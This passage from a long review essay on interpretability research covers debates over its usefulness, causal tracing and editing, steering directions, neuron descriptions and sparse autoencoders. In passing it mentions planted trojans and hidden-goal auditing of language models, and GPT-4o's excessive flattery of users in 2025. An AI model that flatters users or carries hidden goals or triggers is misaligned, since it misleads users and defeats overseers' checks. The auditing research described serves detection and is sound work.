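The benchmark also left out most of the research that Casper was criticising. He explained that he knew of no other tools suited to the task, since most methods analyse how a network handles particular examples. A correct account of a circuit may not reveal a hidden trigger. Casper would reply that this is the problem with such research, but a score on one task can't show whether circuit research will be useful for another, such as predicting the effects of editing the network.

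### Judging a tool too early

Several readers thought Casper was asking for results too soon. One commenter on *EIS II* compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise. People judged them by a separate standard, and they eventually became good. The comparison is fair, but interpretability still needs measurement. Engineers could compare an electric car's range with a petrol car's and see the gap closing, and benchmarks could show similar progress in interpretability.

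Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research commented on Casper's first post that useful tools might be missing because researchers had a clear plan but some of its components did not exist yet. That would not worry him much. He was more worried that researchers had only a rough idea that this sort of work must help, because then nobody could tell whether it was on track. Casper said he knew of no written example of a clear plan. Neel Nanda, who had taken apart the network that adds on a circle, offered the work on superposition as an example. He argued that researchers could not properly study circuits in language models until they understood superposition, which was why Anthropic's team concentrated on it. On that view, toy models like the one with five features in two dimensions should eventually lead to tools that work on large models, and researchers can check whether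 they do.

Other defenders did not think a plan was necessary. One reader of the essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* objected that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Christopher Potts of Stanford later made a similar argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. The list shows that early dismissal can be wrong, but not how often, because it contains only fields that succeeded.

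Potts also conceded much of the engineers' case. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of its training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that helped. Potts said he still had no success story in safety to point to. He recommended testing behavior extensively in the short term and investing in interpretability over the long term, for when such tests begin to fail.

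### Biology and clinical trials

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google Brain, had argued for more basic science at the end of 2022, shortly before Casper's posts appeared. She cited some of the same failures as Casper, including saliency maps that look alike for trained and untrained networks, and agreed that many tools did not do what people expected. But she blamed the engineers' way of working, because researchers had built the tools by trial and error, guided by intuitions about what an explanation should look like, without knowing enough about the networks they were explaining.

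Her example was a discovery by a team at the University of Tübingen that image networks respond more to texture than to shape. If a heatmap highlights the outline of an elephant, a person would naturally conclude that the network recognises the elephant's shape, but it may be responding to the texture of the skin. Somebody who knows about the Tübingen finding will read the heatmap more carefully and could design a better tool.

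Kim compared the field with drug development, which needs both clinical trials and sciences such as biology and genetics. Trials show whether a drug works, while biology suggests which drugs to try and why one might fail. The comparison also supports Casper, because nobody would approve a drug based on its biology alone, and the planted triggers were an attempt at something like a trial. Casper and his coauthors on the survey also wanted exploratory research to continue. They disagreed with Kim mainly about what the field lacked. Casper thought that exploration and toy problems took up too much of the effort in mechanistic interpretability, whereas Kim thought that the field had plenty of trial and error and too few principles.

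Later researchers also planted faults in language models. The conference that hosted the image competition held another for finding trojans in language models, and *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to hidden goals. The demand for usefulness also spread beyond its first advocates. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made it central when it changed course in 2025, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a speaker describes the new question as "what can we do with this technique?" Researchers who did not make usefulness their main standard still adopted part of the demand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims about a network should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

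## 2023 to 2025: description, prediction and control give different verdicts

In Casper's parable, Alice's evidence about the faulty network did not help her repair it, and from 2023 researchers measured the same gap in real language models. They could test whether someone understands a network by asking them to describe its parts correctly, predict its behavior on new inputs, or change one behavior as intended without disturbing the rest. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Under this definition, description is a means to prediction and control. The tests often give different answers, so the choice of test matters.

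### Explaining, predicting and intervening

Philosophers once thought that explanation and prediction were the same thing. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, asked why the mercury in a thermometer first drops and then rises when somebody plunges it into hot water. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass does. They gave such explanations a general form:

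conditions C₁, C₂, … + general laws L₁, L₂, … → event E

The event has to follow logically from the conditions and the laws. Anybody who knew these beforehand could have predicted that the mercury would drop, so for Hempel and Oppenheim an explanation differs from a prediction only in that the event has already happened. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone. They also required an explanation to have testable consequences, at least in principle.

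Other philosophers began to attack this symmetry in the late 1950s. The usual counterexample is a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that to explain something is to know how it would have been different if somebody had intervened on its causes. The barometer fails this requirement, since forcing its needle down doesn't cause a storm.

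Statisticians have a more practical reason to separate the two. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, started from a standard formula for the average squared error of a model's predictions:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model can remove, bias is the error from using a wrong model, and variance is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample. Researchers who want an explanation try to remove the bias. Those who want predictions try to reduce the total error, which is sometimes smaller with a false model. Suppose a fertiliser makes plants grow 0.1 cm above a known normal height, and individual plants vary with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A researcher who predicts from the average of 25 fertilised plants has an expected squared error of 1 + 0 + 1/25 = 1.04. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the fertiliser does nothing has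 one of 1 + 0.1² + 0 = 1.01.

Shmueli also pointed out that theories concern abstract things, such as trust, while data contain only measurements that stand for them. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they make claims about a model's "truthfulness" but measure activations and answers to a particular list of questions.

### Where a model stores a fact

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", and researchers have tried to find the layers that hold the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2022, called causal tracing. The researcher records the model's activations on the prompt, then runs the prompt again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". In one example the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers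 of the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

An effect of 1 means that those layers carried enough information to restore the answer completely. Meng's group also built ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They chose an early layer because the tracing effects were largest there on average.

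Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing was a good guide for individual facts. Been Kim, who had just argued that the field needed more basic science, was one of the co-authors. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at a layer, used ROME at that layer to implant a false answer, and scored the result:

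edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. They did this at nine layers. If knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

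Part of the result comes from ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and left few failures for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to predict, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

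They suggested that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, causal tracing does measure where the information is as the model processes a prompt, but that need not be the best place to intervene. They tested only short English prompts about simple facts, on two models that were already small for their time.

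Researchers also reason in the opposite direction. If editing part of a network changes a behavior, they take the change as evidence that the part is responsible for that behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where this evidence looked strong. An earlier study had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and had made the model more truthful by adding a direction at those heads. Wang and Veitch found that the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

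Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these were each enough on their own, though none had a high probing accuracy. The chosen heads had looked special mainly because the original editing method was far from the best.

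### Descriptions of neurons, with a score

Also in 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 then used the description to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of some text. The description's score was the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. This tests how well a description predicts one neuron's activations, not what the model will write.

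Of 307,200 neurons, over 1,000 (roughly one in 300) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI added that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text because it only captured a correlation.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 neurons with such scores and audited 300 of them. They had a language model write sentences containing things a description covered, and searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire. The neurons fired on 64% of the cases their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases where the neurons fired. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

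The original score could miss such errors because GPT-4 made its guesses on only ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The description would usually get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

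Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could take a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt about another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found little to no effect. This is good evidence that changing single neurons is a poor way to change what the model does. It is weaker evidence against the descriptions, because if a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them will do little. OpenAI had also warned that its descriptions covered only what makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might help keep count of sentences.

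### Reading a concept and pushing on it

Researchers often use a single direction both as a probe and for steering. Some arithmetic shows why one direction may not be best for both. Take the average activations on texts that have some property, such as being true, and subtract the average on texts that lack it:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Steering commonly adds this mean difference. A probe has to sort individual texts, so it should give less weight to activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If Σ describes that variation, and both groups of texts are bell-shaped with the same spread, the direction that separates them best is:

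w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Suppose two activations are each 1 higher on average for true statements than for false ones, and they vary independently with variances of 1 and 9. The best probe weights them 1 and 1/9. But turning a typical false statement into a typical true one means raising both by the same amount. The direction of that change is about 39 degrees from the probe's direction.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions by replacing Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. As λ increases, the direction moves from near the best probe toward the mean difference. They scaled each push to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would do better just because the push was stronger. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer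 and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, which bears on universality. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Steering directions transferred less well in 11 of 12 pairs, although only three pairs gave a clear result by the criteria they had set in advance. Two models may be more alike in how they represent a concept than in how they respond to steering along it.

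The gap between detection and control can be much wider, or absent. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that surrounds its output with unwanted formatting marks when asked for JSON, a format for structured data. One direction distinguished marked from clean output, and adding it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

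Questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, gave a different result. The model's activations separated these perfectly from questions about real things. But when Galeone and colleagues added the mean difference between the two groups to the activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers. This difference was almost at right angles to the direction that made the model refuse. Such angles turned out not to predict which behaviors a researcher can steer, though Galeone and colleagues had hoped they would.

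*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a different measure, which may do better. It is high when a concept lines up with the step that turns activations into words. Across 24 families of concepts, its rank correlation with the strongest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. If that result holds for less controlled concepts, researchers could know beforehand when a direction that detects a concept will also work for steering.

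### Can an explanation help somebody predict?

In 2026 several groups scored explanations by whether they helped an observer predict what a model would do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. When explaining a user's script, the model gave the range of the function randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". Anyone can therefore edit the prompt to check the explanation that the names caused the mistake.

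An AI agent found thousands of such cases, mostly in real conversations, and tested each with several edits. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior, some true and some false. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the studied model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, and the last two describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies.

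The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever a causal link between them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link only 0.6% of the time. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier because a planted behavior tends to show up in the activations as a concept with no source in the prompt. This is more reason to doubt that success with Casper's trojans would carry over to natural faults. The result does not apply to steering or circuit analysis, because the predictor could not intervene on the model, which would have amounted to running the experiment.

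Prediction scores can also be too high. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of small text classifiers, with and without explanations. They chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have guessed at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without any information about the classifier.

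Explanations added little to these scores. For a classifier that told dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against a dentist, and another listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for one, yet both had an average score of 0.712. Poché and colleagues also tried hiding the classes behind labels such as "Class_1", but then the highest-scoring explanation just revealed the real class name. Explanations helped more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the predictors could not easily work out the answer without them.

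Comparing against predictors who get no explanation avoids part of this problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that models' explanations of their own answers do help an observer predict their behavior. It also finds signs that models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such signs when they trained models to predict their own behavior, because a different model trained on the same data did equally well.

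### What success at control proves

The table collects cases in which a method passed one test and failed another.

| Case | What succeeded | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing facts in GPT-J (Hase and colleagues) | Description: restoring certain layers brings the right answer back | Control: those layers are no better to edit than others |
| Trained edits at random attention heads (Wang and Veitch) | Control: the model becomes more truthful | Description: nothing marks those heads as the home of truthfulness |
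| GPT-4's best descriptions of neurons (Huang and colleagues) | Prediction: guesses match the activations on ten excerpts | Description and control: many errors on other text, and little effect from changing the neuron |
| Questions about invented things (Galeone and colleagues) | Prediction: the activations separate invented from real perfectly | Control: adding the mean difference produces more made-up answers |
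| Guessing a classifier's answers from class names (Poché and colleagues) | Prediction: scores above 0.7 | Description: the predictor has learned nothing about the classifier |

Researchers in the biological framing care most about description, because they want to know how a particular network does something. They use interventions mainly to check their descriptions. Researchers in the physical framing care most about prediction, and they judge a law by whether it gives the right numbers for networks that nobody has measured yet. Engineers usually want control. To stop a model from inventing capital cities, an engineer can use the refusal direction without knowing why the model invents them, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An engineer who only has to monitor a model may be content with a probe, even if steering along its direction has no useful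 effect.

Control alone is weak evidence of understanding because a strong enough intervention gives the desired result at many places in a network. For example, steering a model towards refusal will make it refuse questions about Norlandia, whatever causes it to invent facts about the country. Comparing the edit with edits at random locations helps, but Wang and Veitch showed that the comparison is fair only if the random locations get equally good edits.

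Description alone has the opposite weakness, because it can be too vague to refute, as Leavitt and Morcos had complained. The bare claim that a neuron "represents honesty" fails Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be testable. Few published descriptions are that vague. "Fires on days of the week" predicts activations, and the sentence about Thursday was evidence against it. But these descriptions mostly imply nothing about the model's behavior.

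A researcher can meet both objections by using the description to predict the exact result of an intervention. *Zoom In* had proposed this for edits to single weights. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model had to answer "Sacramento" if their account was right, and a crude intervention would be unlikely to produce that answer.

A description that has passed this kind of test can also help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, the model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits. They swapped activations between runs to find where the model held its intermediate results, such as whether the price was above the lower limit. For a new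 question, they transplanted those results into runs on familiar questions and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, it was probably using its usual method, and its answer was probably right.

On familiar kinds of question, this method predicted correct answers about as well as the model's own confidence did, or slightly better. Its advantage was clearer when researchers changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. On the unfamiliar versions of the tasks, it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The method works only where researchers already have at least a partial account of the mechanism, and they have none for most of what language models do.

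## 2023 to 2026: sparse autoencoders as a microscope

Interpretability researchers began adopting sparse autoencoders in 2023 because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to study individually. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool to find features for Texas and California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then replaced the Texas features with the California ones. Like early microscopes, sparse autoencoders soon produced striking results, and researchers then had to find out how much of what they saw came from the tool itself.

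### Why single neurons seemed the wrong unit

Language models also had neurons that responded to unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition could explain this, because a neuron will fire for every feature whose direction includes it.

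The same theory suggested a remedy, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Superposition is useful only when features are rare, so the activations at any moment should be the sum of a few features. Researchers could therefore look for a set of directions that can rebuild the activations using only a few directions at a time. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had worked on the same problem, called sparse dictionary learning, in the 1990s to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

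A dictionary of directions could also help with some neurons that have several meanings for reasons other than superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three such reasons.

### From activations to features and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text, records the activations h at one place in the model and trains the autoencoder on them. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a list z with one score for each feature:

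z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of weights, b_enc is a list of constants, and σ replaces negative scores with zero. The list is much longer than h, often dozens of times as long. The second half, the decoder, has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results:

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training lowers a loss with two parts:

L = |h − h′|² + α Σ zᵢ

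The first part measures how badly the autoencoder reproduced the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and α sets its strength. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k highest scores.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for citations, (0, 1) for dialogue and (0.6, 0.8) for Korean text. Each neuron then fires for two kinds of text. Suppose also that the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction and the activations, and that the autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring feature (k = 1). For activations of (3, 4), citations score 3, dialogue scores 4, and Korean scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The autoencoder keeps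 only Korean, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activations.

Citations at 3 and dialogue at 4 would also add up to (3, 4). The penalty would be 7α for that combination and 5α for Korean alone, so training favours Korean. But the text could have been a conversation about citations. The autoencoder can't distinguish the two cases from (3, 4) alone, so its result depends on the assumption that few features are active at once.

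The penalty also distorts the scores. With α = 1, if Korean gets a score of s, the loss is (5 − s)² + s, which is lowest when s is 4.5. The autoencoder then returns (2.7, 3.6), which is too small only because the penalty grows with the score.

Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that activations are sums of features. A model might be able to read both "elephant" and "large" from the same activations. If the direction for elephants already includes their size, a sum that contains both features counts the size twice.

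### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. They split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. "Monosemantic" means having one meaning. When a person rated how interpretable the neurons were on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not think of any hypothesis about it.

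Until May 2024, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. That month, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling. Their autoencoders had up to 34 million features. They chose the settings using scaling laws, formulas that relate an autoencoder's loss to its size and the length of its training.

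Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. The researchers could also steer the model with the features, much as a biologist tests part of an organism by intervening on it. However, Wang and Veitch showed with attention heads that a successful intervention does not prove that the researcher has found a unit the model itself uses.

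### Known and blank samples

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder on a known sample by generating activations from features they made up. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) confirmed an earlier finding that sparse autoencoders recover such features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty is in the right range and the dictionary is large enough. The paper's main experiment used the equivalent of a blank sample, transformers with random weights.

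They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they prepared versions that had learned little or nothing. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. They also used the weights from before training.

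Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in pieces of text were the ones that had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

The saliency maps that Leavitt and Morcos criticised had failed a similar test, but this result is less damaging. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared. Scores for the control were close to chance, so the autoencoders didn't produce interpretable features from noise.

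The randomised models still received real text, which has sparse structure of its own, because any particular word is rare. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sum of features, h = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies them by a grid of weights W gives

Wh = (WD)z

The list of scores z has not changed, and only the directions are new. An autoencoder can find these directions and report a feature for the word "cat". The activations do contain that feature, although the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more. Either way, a high interpretability score shows that a feature is easy to describe but not that training created it.

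To look for what training adds, they measured how many different tokens activated each feature:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3. In trained models the score rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if features become more abstract. In randomised models it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way.

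Results from other models are also more favorable to autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smallest models than in their largest. An earlier study of chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely test autoencoders on random models and stop treating the average score as sufficient evidence. They did not claim that autoencoders miss what a model has learned.

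### Two runs on the same data

A microscopist expects to see the same thing when looking at the same sample twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. An autoencoder's features come in an arbitrary order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other and maximizes the pairs' overall similarity.

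They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

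Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, changing only the random seed, and the two shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. In Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30% of 131,000. They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight. Autoencoders with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

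Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity to the closest feature in the other run was only 0.10. Each run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

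How much the features overlap between training runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that standard autoencoders learned similar features from different starting points. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with a sparsity penalty than with TopK, and noted that earlier studies with over 90% overlap had used smaller dictionaries.

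Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed defence of autoencoders on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

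| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| How often a feature fires, on average | 0.44% of tokens | 0.18% of tokens |
| Descriptions that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Share of the layer's dimensions the group effectively spans | 80% to 81% | 59% to 65% |

Gerasimov and colleagues then deleted features from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

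The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but as a group they kept occupying the same region of activation space. An example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But no cosine between directions from different sets is above 0.67, so by the usual threshold the two runs share no features.

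Fel and colleagues' loop for curves in InceptionV1 could cause this variation between runs, since nothing about a continuous loop determines where one feature should end and the next begin. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. A researcher who needs repeatable features can therefore get more of them by doing several runs, but this does not support the claim that every entry in a dictionary is a natural unit of the model.

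### What the reconstruction loses

A perfect reconstruction would leave the model's predictions unchanged when a researcher put it in place of the original activations. Researchers often report how close they get with a measure called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the language model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the autoencoder recovers (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss.

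Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that such numbers understate how much worse a language model has become, because small improvements in loss take large increases in training compute. If each doubling of compute cut the loss by 4%, going from 2.4 to 2.0 would take about four and a half doublings, or 22 times the compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits would require autoencoders at several layers at once, which could do more damage. The part of the activations that autoencoders miss might also contain many rare features that hardly affect the average loss.

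Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. He called the comparison with zeros misleading and proposed judging autoencoders by explainability as well as by the loss of performance. Neel Nanda also agreed, but cautioned that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for converting a loss into compute. He guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway. Biologists learned a great deal from microscopes, which also leave out most of what is in a cell, but they did not try to reproduce the cell's behavior from the image. Researchers who build circuits from these features do hope to account for the model's behavior.

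### Back to the neuron

Much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders came from the belief that neurons were hard to interpret. In 2026 several groups challenged that belief, including Arora and colleagues with their finding about sparsity. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had largely misread the neurons. He had helped to start the study of single neurons with the curve detectors and by then worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

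Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, so he treated the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how weak an activation the researcher still examines and on what counts as one job. He called the essay a working hypothesis and warned readers not to rely too heavily on the percentages.

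He thought neurons had looked worse for two reasons. First, the tools were limited. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". Second, neurons add new meanings to their original one during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the end result would look like an arbitrary mixture to somebody who hadn't seen the earlier stages.

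Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons he could easily interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He and Olah had found the circuit that seemed to spread a car across dog neurons, the original example of superposition in *Zoom In*. He now thinks it was a mistake, because no later neuron uses the combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

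The same summary gives two sceptical responses. Christopher Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both points are compatible with Cammarata's estimate, since knowing each neuron's main job does not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce an answer together.

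In November, Cammarata's colleagues published firmer measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. On the illustrative assumption used above, that is equivalent to losing roughly 40% of the training compute, much less than in Bushnaq's estimate for one autoencoder. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a language model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because random text is seldom close to what a neuron detects. A harder test was to write new text from the descriptions, and some of that text activated the neurons more strongly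 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

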